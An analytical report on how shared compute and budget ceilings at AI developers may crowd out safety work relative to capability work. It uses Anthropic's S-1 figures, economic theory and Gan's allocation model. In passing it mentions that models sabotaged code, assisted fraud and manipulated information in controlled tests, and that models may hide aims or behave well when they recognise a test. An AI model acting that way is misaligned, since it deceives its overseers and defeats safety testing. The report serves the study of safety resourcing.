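# How internal budget ceilings affect safety work relative to capability work at AI developers

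## How AI developers divide compute, staff and money

AI developers are the companies that build large general-purpose models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each divides limited resources among making models more capable, making them less likely to cause harm, and serving the people who use them. A budget ceiling is a fixed total that all of a company's teams draw on. A company can also set up a protected allocation, which is a part of that total reserved for one purpose that managers are forbidden to move elsewhere.

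Safety work (the research, testing, monitoring and security meant to make models less likely to cause harm) may do badly under a ceiling with no such reserve, because much of its value is hard to show when managers settle the budget. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens at AI developers, and most of it comes from the developers themselves. What they have published about their spending shows which resources are scarce and roughly how they divide them.

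### The four limits

Money is the most familiar limit, but a company cannot convert it at will into the other three, which are headcount, testing time and compute. Headcount, the number of positions a team may fill, limits how many experiments people can design and how many results they can read. Testing time is the period between finishing a model and its planned release, and extra staff do little to shorten a test whose steps must happen in order. Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train, study and run models, which in practice means hours on specialised chips in data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies.

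Compute is the largest expense. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's hardware and finances, estimated in February 2026 that compute made up 54 to 62 percent of costs at Anthropic and two smaller firms, MiniMax and Z.ai, with staff below 25 percent. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending, so the staff figure is based mainly on the two smaller firms. The compute estimate is consistent with Anthropic's own accounts. In 2025 the company spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, or 58 percent, on compute and infrastructure, according to Reuters in *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026).

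A large expense is not necessarily a tight limit, though. The reason to think compute is the tight limit comes mostly from the S-1 that Anthropic made public on 26 October 2026. An S-1 is the prospectus an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic was not short of money, since it held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. About $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on financial instruments that can convert into shares, as The Indian Express explained in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), and the operating loss was $693 million.

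Anthropic could not buy enough chips quickly. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that it had worked in a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". The company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and under its largest contracts with Google and Amazon it owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the chips. It can add short-term rentals at a higher price per unit. Within a quarter, then, the total is close to fixed and most of the cost is already committed, so managers mainly have to decide who gets the chips.

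Other buyers are in the same position as Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes tight supply across the industry and a rise of about 30 percent in the hourly price of AI chips during the year. It names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes.

The ceiling is fixed over a quarter but rises very fast over a year. Epoch AI estimated in *The finances of AI* (November 2026) that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Also, a company's tightest limit is not necessarily the tightest for each of its teams. A safety team may have all the chips it can use but too few people to run experiments on them, or it may have enough of both but only ten days before a launch.

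### Three uses of one pool

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides a developer's compute into three uses: serving customers, capability work and safety work. Serving customers means running finished models, which engineers call inference, to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. Capability work means training stronger models and testing better methods for building them. All three uses run on the same chips, so time spent on one is unavailable to the others.

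In the passage of its S-1 that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. The chips are interchangeable, so one that serves customers in the morning can run an experiment in the afternoon. The company also plans and assesses this compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", which is close to a textbook budget ceiling. The passages that Gan and Tom's Hardware quote mention no protected share for safety, though managers could keep one that outsiders never see.

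This interchangeability has limits. Anthropic warns investors that if its needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly. Epoch AI notes in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) that when customers use a model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, the developer may not control the chips that run it. If so, the developer cannot switch those chips to research of any kind.

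The accounts in the S-1 are the clearest public evidence of how one developer splits its compute. Tom's Hardware took or estimated the figures below from those accounts.

| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
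| Free access, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Paying customers' share, at most | 44% | 27% |

Gan uses the same filing to estimate the minimum share of Anthropic's compute spending that did not go to serving paying customers. He counts the whole cost of revenue as compute for paying customers, which gives the largest share they could account for. By this method, paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73 percent went elsewhere. For the full year 2025, the figures are at most 38 percent for paying customers and at least 62 percent for everything else.

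The 73 percent covers more than capability research. It includes use of Claude, Anthropic's model, by people who don't pay for it. Excluding the estimated share for those users leaves about 66 percent, which still includes Anthropic's internal use of Claude and safety work, which the accounts don't list separately. The accounts therefore put bounds on the customers' share of the pool but don't show how the rest is divided between safety and capability work.

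Even so, the two columns show that paying customers' share fell by more than a third in a year when revenue rose fourteenfold and demand exceeded supply. This is partly because each customer became cheaper to serve. But Gan also infers that Anthropic sells less inference than customers would buy so that it can keep compute for research, and he points out that the company calls itself "first and foremost a research lab". If he is right, safety work at Anthropic may well compete for new chips mainly with capability work, and less with paying customers than one might expect at a company about to sell shares.

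For other developers there are only outside estimates, which Gan collects. In these estimates, OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, and Anthropic put in about 60 percent in 2025. The Anthropic estimate is close to the 62 percent bound its accounts later gave, which lends some support to the method, though the bound includes compute for free users as well as research. No published accounts allow a similar check on the OpenAI figures. Taken at face value, the figures show research's share of compute spending falling at OpenAI from 2024 to 2025 and customers' share falling at Anthropic from 2025 to 2026, so there seems to be no standard split.

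The two companies also account for chips differently. When a cloud company sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the chips. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the chips Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks those chips may have amounted to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting them all as serving customers would lower a research share of 50 percent to 40 percent.

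Epoch AI finds that final training runs, which produce the released models, take a small fraction of spending on research compute. Excluding the Hailuo family of models, the fraction at MiniMax was around 12 percent, similar to OpenAI's. Most of the rest presumably goes to experiments and trial runs, many small enough that a manager could choose between one of them and a safety project.

There is little public information about who makes those trades. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split. Formal control of the company is easier to trace. Reuters reports that a majority of the seven co-founders will direct a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on key corporate matters, including the election of some directors. That establishes who can appoint the people in charge, but not how the company handles a safety team's routine requests for chips.

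Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI typically receive their compute from a parent company that has other uses for it. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind gets somewhat less than half of the total. A safety team at one of these laboratories therefore faces two ceilings, first the one the parent company sets for the laboratory and then the one the laboratory sets for the team.

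### What counts as safety work

Some kinds of safety work are easier to measure than others. Refusal rates are among the easiest measures to produce. An evaluator can send a model a thousand harmful requests, count how many it declines, and compare the result with last month's model in a single morning. Scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, are just as quick to produce. These numbers can mislead, because a model that also refuses harmless requests will have a high refusal rate, but they are available in time for a budget meeting.

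Evidence that a model has no hidden aims (goals that its developers did not intend and that it does not reveal) is at the other end, because a clean test result is hard to interpret. Reuters reports that Anthropic's researchers have seen models sabotage code, assist fraud and manipulate information in controlled tests. Such a finding is solid because researchers can show the transcript. If researchers find nothing in the same tests, the model may have no such aim, they may have missed the situation that brings it out, or the model may have behaved well because it recognised a test. A year of good work can therefore end in somewhat better-founded confidence, without a number to report.

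Gan encounters this problem in his theoretical account of how a developer should divide its compute. Testing the account would require knowing how much a particular piece of safety work reduces the assessed danger, and he says explicitly that counts of publications or evaluation tasks do not measure this. This report calls such work "hard-to-measure work", meaning that its value cannot be read reliably from any number available when managers decide the budget.

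Some work serves both safety and capability. Training a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it less likely to do damage and a better product. A tool that lets researchers see why a model reached a wrong answer can expose a dangerous tendency or an ordinary bug. These projects don't fit neatly into either category, so every reported share of resources for safety depends on the rule used to count them.

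Safety's measured share depends heavily on the counting rule. In an invented example, a developer has 100 units of research compute, of which 5 go to projects that only improve safety, 10 to projects that improve both safety and capability, and 85 to capability alone. Safety's share is 5 percent if the mixed projects are excluded, 10 percent if they are split evenly, and 15 percent if they are counted in full. If research is two thirds of all compute, safety's share of the total is between about 3 and 10 percent, depending on the same choice. The developer could honestly report any of these figures. Gan notes that Anthropic's published share, about 6 percent of research compute, rests on best-effort labels for a single week. A developer can still track its share over time under a questionable rule if it applies the rule consistently, but such a rule usually makes comparisons between companies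 unreliable.

The share of resources that goes to safety also depends on which resource is measured. Reading a model's outputs by hand takes many working hours and hardly any compute, while retraining a model dozens of times to see when a bad habit appears takes a lot of compute and few working hours. A developer could therefore devote a large share of its staff but a tiny share of its compute to safety.

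### Two claims to test

Crowding out occurs when more spending or effort on one activity reduces spending or effort on another that draws on the same limited resource. Because AI developers' resources are growing so fast, safety work can receive a smaller share and still grow. If a developer's compute quadruples in a year while safety's share drops from 8 percent to 4, safety teams have twice the compute they had before. Whether they are worse off depends on how much more there is to check in the stronger models, which the share alone doesn't show. The share is still the better measure of a budget rule's effect, because it reflects how managers divided the new compute between safety and other work.

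The first claim is that safety work receives a smaller part of the compute, staff, money or testing time when it shares a ceiling with capability work than when it has a protected allocation. A low share alone does not establish this, because managers might give safety 5 percent under any rule if the teams have no good use for more. The evidence has to involve a comparison, such as between a company before and after it changes its rule, or between similar organisations with different rules. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a fifth of its compute to one safety programme is the obvious case to examine.

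There is also a reasonable case for a single pool of chips over a protected share for safety. Managers can quickly move chips from a single pool to safety work, and a protected share can become a maximum. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic has delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, so a company with a single pool does sometimes hold back capability work. The delay does not show whether safety teams received any of the chips it freed.

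The second claim is that a shared ceiling shifts safety work towards what is easy to measure. This could be true even where the first claim is false. A developer might keep safety's share at 6 percent for years while tests that produce refusal rates and benchmark scores expand and the search for hidden aims in models loses staff and chips. Safety's total share would not show this change, so testing the second claim requires a breakdown by kind of safety work, counted the same way each year.

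## Theory: why one shared budget can favour work that is easy to measure

Both claims have a basis in economic theory that predates today's AI industry. One part of that theory covers an employee who divides a working week between tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Another covers a head office that divides a fixed sum among divisions whose managers know more about their own projects than it does. Economists developed these theories with teachers, salespeople and conglomerates in mind, so the theories apply to an AI developer only to the extent that their assumptions hold there.

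### How an employee divides a week

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages when they could pay for results. One of their examples is teaching, where standardised tests measure how well pupils learn basic skills but nothing comparable measures curiosity or creative thinking. Critics of paying teachers by test scores argued that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out.

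An AI researcher could face the same choice. Suppose she spends t1 hours a week raising a model's score on a benchmark and t2 hours looking for hidden aims in the model. Her employer pays a fixed wage plus a reward, a, for each unit of measured progress, but nothing extra for the search, because it has no measure of how well she does it.

The model assumes that the burden of working depends only on total effort, t1 + t2, so an hour of either task is equally tiring. It also assumes that people will work up to some number of hours a week without any reward for results, and that beyond that point each further hour is more burdensome than the one before.

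If a is above zero, however small, the researcher earns more from an extra hour on the benchmark than from an equally tiring hour on hidden aims, which earns her nothing. She therefore gains by moving hours from hidden aims to the benchmark until t2 is zero. The size of a affects only the length of her week, since she adds hours until another one is no longer worth the effort. If a is zero, she has no reason to prefer either task and will accept whatever split her employer asks for.

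Holmstrom and Milgrom then consider an unmeasured task that is essential, meaning the work is worth nothing without it. Under a fixed wage, the employee still works some hours willingly, and the employer can ask for the best split of those hours and get something of value. If the employer rewards the measured task, the employee drops the essential one and the work is worth nothing. If the employer penalises the measured task, the employee drops it and works fewer hours, which is also worse than the fixed wage. The fixed wage is therefore best, even when the employee doesn't mind risk and even when the employer can measure the rewarded task perfectly.

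Suppose a researcher's weekly work is worth √(t1 × t2), where t1 is the hours she spends on the benchmark and t2 the hours she spends on the other task. Without a reward, she works 40 hours. If she splits them equally, her work is worth √(20 × 20) = 20. A reward for benchmark progress might lengthen her week to 50 hours, but she would spend them all on the benchmark, so her work would be worth √(50 × 0) = 0. If the employer could measure both tasks and reward them equally, the same 50 hours split evenly would be worth 25.

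The conclusion depends on the square root, which makes the search for hidden aims essential. If the value were t1 + t2, 50 hours on the benchmark would be worth more than any split of 40 hours, and the reward would be a good idea. Real safety work probably lies between these cases. A developer that neglects the search for hidden aims for a quarter can still sell its product, but the product may be much more dangerous than the developer thinks.

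The all-or-nothing result also depends on the two tasks being perfect substitutes for the person doing them. Holmstrom and Milgrom give a more general formula for the best reward on the measured task. When the employer measures that task without error, and the employee still does some of both tasks, it is

a = B1 − B2 × (C12 / C22)

B1 and B2 are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C22 is how fast the unmeasured task becomes more tiring as the employee does more of it, and C12 is how much effort on one task adds to the strain of the other. Suppose B1, B2 and C22 all equal 1. If the tasks don't affect each other, C12 is 0 and the best reward for the measured work is 1, its full value. If they compete for the same energy and C12 is 0.5, the best reward falls to 0.5. If doing one makes the other easier and C12 is −0.5, it rises to 1.5.

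That last case matters for projects that serve both safety and capability. A researcher who builds a tool for tracing a model's wrong answers may find it easier to look for hidden aims afterwards. In that case, a reward for capability work also encourages some safety work. This requires that one kind of work make the other easier for the researcher. Safety and capability results might also be worth more to the company together than apart, but Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this kind of complementarity does not affect the best reward in a similar way.

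Many people at AI developers presumably care about safety whether or not their employer rewards it. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse a similar case, in which employees do personal business on company time. An employee divides her hours so that the next hour of personal business brings as much satisfaction as the next hour of rewarded work brings pay. Suppose that a researcher's satisfaction from the next hour of safety work is 10 divided by the hours she already spends on it. If capability work earns a reward of 0.5 an hour, she does 20 hours of safety work, and if it earns 1, she does 10. Higher rewards would reduce her safety work further, but never to zero.

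Gibbs (2021), in *Job Design, Learning & Intrinsic Motivation*, reaches a similar result for employees who enjoy learning. In his model, incentive pay doesn't reduce their enjoyment, but it shifts their effort from learning to output. A developer whose staff care about the unmeasured work can therefore reasonably expect their effort on it to decline gradually. The experiments described later in this report test how large such shifts are.

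Holmstrom and Milgrom cite field evidence that fits their theory. Among makers of electronic components, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force or used independent representatives was how hard managers thought it was to measure an individual's sales. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants in the same chains typically have no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Both patterns would be expected if firms weaken incentives to protect unmeasured work such as customer goodwill. However, they are correlations, and they concern pay. An AI developer that pays no bonus for benchmark scores might still draw staff away from unmeasured work if they believe that capability results get people promoted.

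### Separate jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom propose giving the two kinds of work to different people. In their model, the employer does best by making each task one person's responsibility, grouping the easiest tasks to measure into one job and the hardest into another, and strongly rewarding results only in the first job. The second job also has a lighter workload. This holds even if the two people are identical before the employer assigns the work.

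A safety team with its own staff and no benchmark targets is roughly this arrangement. It works only where the tasks can be separated, and Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can regroup tasks. A factory worker who makes parts also determines their quality, so an employer can't assign speed and quality to different workers. Some safety work can't be separated from capability work either. The engineer who trains a model makes hundreds of small choices about data and shortcuts that affect how it behaves, and a separate team can check them only afterwards.

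An employer can also protect unmeasured work by restricting the tasks that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that such restrictions should be tightest where performance is hardest to measure, and they offer this as a reason why bureaucracies have rigid rules. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a rule that safety staff may not help with a product launch. The drawback is that the rule forbids this help even when the launch needs it far more than the safety project does.

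Even a well-protected safety team needs chips. If these come from the same pool as everyone else's, then giving safety and capability work to separate staff means the two compete for the company's budget instead of for each researcher's time.

### How headquarters divides a fixed sum

Companies commonly give their divisions less money than the divisions ask for, which economists call capital rationing. Harris and Raviv's *The Capital Budgeting Process* (1996) explains firms' budgeting procedures as a response to information being scattered among managers who have interests of their own. Under these procedures, firms can invest too little when capital is very productive and too much when it isn't.

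In *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, Stein (1997) makes the case for having one budget. Unlike a bank, a head office has control rights over its divisions, so it can move resources from one project to another. Stein calls this winner-picking. Doing it well creates value even if headquarters can't increase the company's total budget. Stein adds that winner-picking may sometimes work better when headquarters oversees a small and focused set of projects, which describes most AI developers better than it describes a conglomerate.

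Stein explains the ceiling itself in a later model. He assumes that chief executives like to run large operations, so they always report that their company's prospects are good. Shareholders can't rely on these reports, and the best they can do is hand over a fixed amount. He notes that the limit can also be physical, such as laboratory space that a firm can't expand in the short run. Anthropic's supply of chips is a limit of this kind, since the company had plenty of cash when it told investors that it was short of compute.

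When one project suddenly looks better, the effect on other projects depends heavily on whether the budget ceiling binds. According to *Capital and Labor Reallocation within Firms*, a study of how companies move resources between plants, theory predicts that when one plant's prospects improve, headquarters should take resources from the others only if the firm is financially constrained. A firm that can raise more money funds the improved plant without taking from the rest. But teams may still compete when there is no ceiling. The model in *Capital Budgeting in a Multidivisional Firm* (Arya, Glover and Young, 1996) has no limit on investment and only worthwhile projects, yet headquarters still does best by ranking projects against each other to decide which to fund, because this helps it control which projects managers choose.

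Another theory suggests that shared budgets favour weaker divisions. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, Scharfstein and Stein describe division managers who spend their time seeking favours, and a headquarters that in effect has to placate them with generous budgets. The result is a kind of socialism in which stronger divisions subsidise weaker ones. This theory predicts that a safety team that looks weak by headquarters' measures will get more money than those measures would justify. Theories of internal budgets therefore differ on how large safety's share will be, and the argument that safety will be underfunded rests mainly on what headquarters can verify.

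### Results that headquarters cannot check

*Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein, 2002) distinguishes hard information, which a manager can prove to superiors, from soft information, which the manager can't credibly pass on. A loan officer may know after years of acquaintance that the owner of a small firm is honest and prudent but have no document to prove it, whereas a mortgage applicant's tax returns can go up the hierarchy unchanged. A benchmark score is hard information, and a safety researcher's judgement that a model is probably not hiding anything is soft.

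Stein's working-paper version (2000) sets out the mechanism. A company has two divisions with two projects each, and four units of capital to divide among them. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad. With Stein's suggested numbers, one unit returns 0.10 in a good project and 0.05 in a bad one, and two units in a good project return 0.19. Each division's manager can make an effort to find out which of the division's projects are good. The chief executive can learn at most whether a division has two good projects.

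Suppose first that each division is guaranteed two units of capital. Half the time a manager has one good project and one bad one, and if he knows which is which, he gains 0.04 by putting both units in the good one. Finding out is worth 0.02 to him on average. Now suppose the chief executive can move capital between divisions. One time in four the other division has two good projects, and if she always notices, she gives it all four units. The manager who loses his capital then can't use what he has learned about his own projects. This lowers the average value of finding out by a quarter, to 0.015, so he makes less effort.

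In Stein's formulas, a company run by an all-knowing planner would earn 0.35 on average. Splitting the capital into fixed halves loses little here, yielding 0.34 if managers are fully informed. A chief executive who moves capital does slightly better, at 0.3475, as long as the managers stay fully informed. If they become so discouraged that they stop finding out about their projects, the total falls to about 0.32. Which arrangement is better depends on how strongly managers respond to the threat of losing their budget, which the model does not determine.

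With hard information the incentives reverse. A manager who can prove that his projects are good may win capital from the other division, which is a strong motive because Stein assumes that managers like to run large operations. If a manager can always prove what he finds, researching his projects is worth more than 0.27 to him, over ten times its value when each division is guaranteed half the capital. Stein concludes that hierarchies do well when information is hard, but he also expects their managers to write too many reports and gather too little of the knowledge that reports can't convey. A safety team under this pressure would expand the tests that produce numbers, which is the second claim about shared ceilings.

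Reporting nothing also puts a division at a disadvantage. A manager who has proof that his projects are bad keeps quiet about it, so the chief executive becomes suspicious of every division that reports nothing. If a manager has an even chance of obtaining results he can prove, then by Stein's formula a division's failure to report raises the probability that both its projects are bad from 25 to 40 percent and lowers the probability that both are good from 25 to 20 percent. A division with good projects that it can't document looks the same as one that is hiding bad projects, and it loses capital whenever the other division proves that it has two good projects.

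In this basic model, both divisions have the same kind of information. At an AI developer, the capability side can probably prove more about the value of its work than the safety side can. Stein's reasoning suggests that the capability side would then win most contests for funding, though he does not prove this case.

The main evidence behind his distinction comes from banking. When large banks take over small ones, they tend to cut lending to small businesses, even though the loans they cut are profitable on average. In *Segment information production and the diversification discount*, Garrett tested the theory on a broad sample of firms from 1985 to 2003, using spending on research and advertising as a proxy for soft information. Firms that spent more on these were less likely to have several divisions, and investors valued conglomerates less if they depended heavily on soft information.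 Some of Garrett's other evidence was mixed, and his results show how different firms are organised but not how any of them divided a budget.

*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2024) provides more direct evidence on budgeting, from a 2010 survey of 115 finance chiefs at diversified, mostly large European companies. Of those who answered, 71 percent agreed that division managers know more about their business than headquarters does, and 56 percent said that these managers try to influence how headquarters allocates capital. Many reported that divisions' financial projections are biased towards winning a larger budget. Relying on hard, easily verified information was among the most important ways firms corrected for this.

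The same survey also gives reasons to doubt that measurable results always decide who gets funding. Headquarters relied heavily on its own soft information, such as its view of a division manager's ability. About 40 percent of capital spending needed no explicit approval from headquarters, and many finance chiefs said that allocations often end up more even than financial criteria alone would suggest. Executives also stressed that staff can be as real a limit as money. The answers are executives' anonymous reports on their own firms, and none concerns AI. About one in nine of the invited companies completed the survey. Still, the answers show that ordinary companies soften the competition for capital in several ways, and AI developers could do so too.

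Delegation is especially relevant to work that is hard to measure. In Harris and Raviv's *Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (1998), a senior manager lets the level below divide capital to save the cost of investigating each proposal. The higher that cost, the more the senior manager delegates. So a chief executive who finds safety projects very hard to judge has a reason to give the head of safety a lump sum and let her divide it. This argument assumes that the two want similar things. It also covers only who chooses among safety projects, not how large the lump sum is.

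### A worked example

A simple example can separate the effect of discounting unproven claims from the effect of the ceiling. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses c units for capability work and s units for safety work. Let the true value of a split be 3 ln c + 1 ln s, where ln is the natural logarithm. The next unit of compute is then worth 3/c in capability work and 1/s in safety work, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and at equal amounts capability work is three times as valuable as safety work. The best split makes 3/c equal to 1/s, because otherwise moving compute from one kind of work to the other would increase the total value. That gives c = 75 and s = 25.

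Now suppose that managers believe only part of what each side claims. They credit capability work with 0.9 of its value, since benchmarks and sales confirm most of it, and safety work with 0.3. They then set 2.7/c equal to 0.3/s, which makes c nine times s and gives safety 10 units. Judged by the true values, the developer loses as much value as it would from a cut of about 9 percent to its total budget.

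Then a new training method doubles the return on capability work. Managers set 5.4/c equal to 0.3/s, and safety's share of the budget falls to about 5.3 units, although the return on safety work has not changed.

Without a ceiling, doubling capability's return does not reduce safety compute. Suppose the developer can buy as much compute as it likes at a fixed price of 0.03 per unit, which gives the same starting point of 90 units for capability work and 10 for safety. It buys safety compute until the credited value of the next unit, 0.3/s, equals 0.03, so s is 10. After capability's return doubles, it buys 180 units for capability work and still buys 10 for safety.

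| Case | Capability | Safety | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 100, full credit | 75 | 25 | 25% |
| Ceiling of 100, full credit, capability's return doubled | 85.7 | 14.3 | 14.3% |
| Ceiling of 100, discounted claims | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Ceiling of 100, discounted claims, capability's return doubled | 94.7 | 5.3 | 5.3% |
| No ceiling, discounted claims, capability's return doubled | 180 | 10 | 5.3% |

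The discount makes safety's share too low to begin with, and the ceiling lets a rise in capability's return take compute away from safety. Even when both kinds of work get full credit, doubling capability's return under a ceiling cuts safety from 25 units to 14.3, which is the right response if the true values are as stated. Crowding out is therefore not always a mistake, but it becomes one when managers' estimates of those values are wrong.

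Safety's share is 5.3 percent in both of the last two rows of the table, although safety has nearly twice as much compute without the ceiling. A falling share alone therefore can't show that a ceiling displaced safety work. The shares match exactly because the value functions are logarithmic, and other functions would give somewhat different shares.

AI developers are between these two cases, because they can rent extra chips at a higher price. If short-term rentals cost 0.045 per unit, the developer in the example would rent none at first. After the return on capability work doubles, it would rent about 27 units and safety work would get 6.7, so rentals reduce the displacement but don't prevent it.

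The example also assumes that the value of safety work stays fixed as models become more capable, which is questionable. Stronger models can do more damage, so the return on safety work may rise along with the return on capability work. If both returns double and managers notice, the split doesn't change, but if managers can measure only the gain from capability work, they will divide the budget as though only that return had doubled. This may be the most serious problem with hard-to-measure work at a fast-moving company, because managers need to update their estimate of its value but can't observe how that value has changed.

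The same arithmetic applies within the safety budget. Suppose that refusal-rate tests and the search for hidden aims are equally valuable, but managers credit 0.9 of the value of the first and 0.3 of the value of the second. They would then give 7.5 of 10 safety units to the tests and 2.5 to the search, although the best split is 5 and 5. Protecting the total safety budget would not correct this distortion, because managers would still divide it using the same faulty estimates.

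### When discounting leads to a shortfall

Managers are right to discount claims that they can't check, and doing so need not underfund safety. Suppose that safety projects are worth 10 on average and that managers know this. A team claims that its project is worth 16. If 30 percent of the variation in such claims reflects real differences and the rest is noise, the best estimate is 10 + 0.3 × (16 − 10), or 11.8. By the same rule, a project with a claimed value of 4 is estimated at 8.2. Across all projects, the estimates average 10, which is the true average.

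The managers in the worked example instead credited 0.3 of the whole claim, which amounts to starting from a belief that safety work is worth nothing until somebody proves otherwise. A project with a claimed value of 16 then gets credit for 4.8. Such a low credit is a mistake only if the claims are better than managers assume. If safety teams exaggerate about threefold, 4.8 could still be the right figure, and the finance chiefs' complaints about inflated projections give managers some reason for suspicion.

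Managers who fund projects whole or not at all can end up funding few safety projects even if their beliefs are correct. Suppose the true values of both safety and capability projects average 10 and follow a bell curve, with about one project in six worth more than 15. Suppose also that the budget is so tight that managers fund only projects they estimate at above 15. If capability claims are 90 percent informative, about 15 percent of capability projects pass. If safety claims are 30 percent informative, only about 3 percent of safety projects pass, because managers rarely have enough evidence to rate one that far above average. If a looser budget lowers the bar to 5, the effect reverses, and about 97 percent of safety projects pass compared with 85 percent of capability projects. A tight ceiling therefore works against the kind of work managers know least about, even when they make the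 best use of what they know, and the remedy is to fund better evidence.

A shortfall that better judgement could have avoided requires a further error, such as managers starting with too low an estimate of safety work's value. Managers can underestimate any kind of work, but the error lasts longer when results are noisy. If a single safety report deserves a weight of 0.3 and a single capability report deserves 0.9, it takes 21 independent safety reports of the same quality to together deserve the weight of one capability report. A manager may discover within weeks that they underrated a training method, but may need years to discover that they underrated the search for hidden aims. If the feared accident is rare, a long period without one will seem to confirm the low estimate.

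Managers may also hold correct beliefs but have no reason to act on them. The executive who divides the compute is an employee too, so the argument about t1 and t2 applies to her. If her board judges her on revenue and benchmark results, moving a unit of compute to safety lowers those results and produces no benefit the board can see. Assigning safety and capability work to different researchers doesn't solve this, because at some level one person is responsible for both. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning implies that this person should have weak incentives on the measured results, which is hard to arrange at a company whose leaders own a lot of its stock.

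Finally, the harm that safety work prevents may fall mostly on people outside the company. Companies do weigh risk to themselves. In Dai, Giroud and colleagues' *A Q Theory of Internal Capital Markets*, a firm allocates resources by its divisions' risk as well as their productivity, but it considers only its own value. Suppose the safety weight of 1 in the worked example counts only the company's share of the benefit, and that share is a third. If everyone's benefit is counted, the weight is 3, equal to capability's, and the best split is 50 and 50. A company with perfect information and honest managers would still choose 25 for safety. Better measurement would not close that gap, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

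## Models of AI compute divided between safety, capability and customers

Economists have recently begun to model how AI developers divide compute among different kinds of work. The most detailed of these models is in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. It assumes that safety work should get more compute and examines whether that compute should come from customers or from capability work. Other models leave out customers and cover how developers divide their resources when racing each other.

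### One developer, three shares

Gan writes x for the share of compute that goes to capability work, s for safety work and i for customers, so that

x + s + i = 1

His baseline allocates 50 percent of compute to capability work, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Total compute doubles every six months however the developer divides it. The developer therefore has a fixed amount to divide at any moment, but a constant 5 percent share gives safety work twice as much compute after six months.

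The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period. This begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI outperforms human experts in every field, which takes 18 months at the baseline shares. During that time, the pace of capability progress is

pace = φ × √(x × K)

K is total compute, and φ is the research productivity of current AI models, which rises tenfold over the period. The pace is proportional to the square root of research compute, so a developer has to quadruple that compute to double the pace.

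The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard, meaning the rate per month at which it happens if it hasn't happened yet, is

hazard = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use for a month, and k is the danger of each gain in ability. Each gain carries danger because nobody fully knows a new model's properties in advance. S is a stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety work at the baseline share adds about 1.03 units to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level of ability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be.

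Extra safety compute has diminishing returns. Gan assumes half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated compute, because a developer learns some of what it needs from studying the models it has released. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute.

In Gan's model, a regulator divides compute between safety, capability and customers to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible, within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, and customers may lose only a set amount of service. In the main results, that amount is 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. Gan values service by the square root of the compute customers get, adjusted for model quality, so each extra chip is worth less to them than the one before.

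### Five more points for safety

If the regulator raises safety's share from 5 to 10 percent, safety knowledge accumulates about 21 percent faster, whoever gives up the compute. If the five points come from capability work, its share falls from 50 to 45 percent and capability progress slows by about 5 percent, since √(0.45/0.50) is about 0.95. If they come from customers, the pace of capability progress doesn't change. The other figures below follow from Gan's formulas.

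| | Customers give up 5 points | Capability work gives up 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability progress | Unchanged | About 5% slower |
| End of the takeoff period | Month 18 | Month 18.6 |
| Services customers lose, as a share of takeoff-period services | 5.7% | 5.8% to 10.8% |
| Probability of catastrophe (75% at baseline) | 65% | 63% |

The delay is only 0.6 months because total compute keeps growing, so a slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages. Slowing down also lowers the danger a little further, since safety knowledge has more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive. But if safety work were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slower research would add more danger through longer exposure than it removed.

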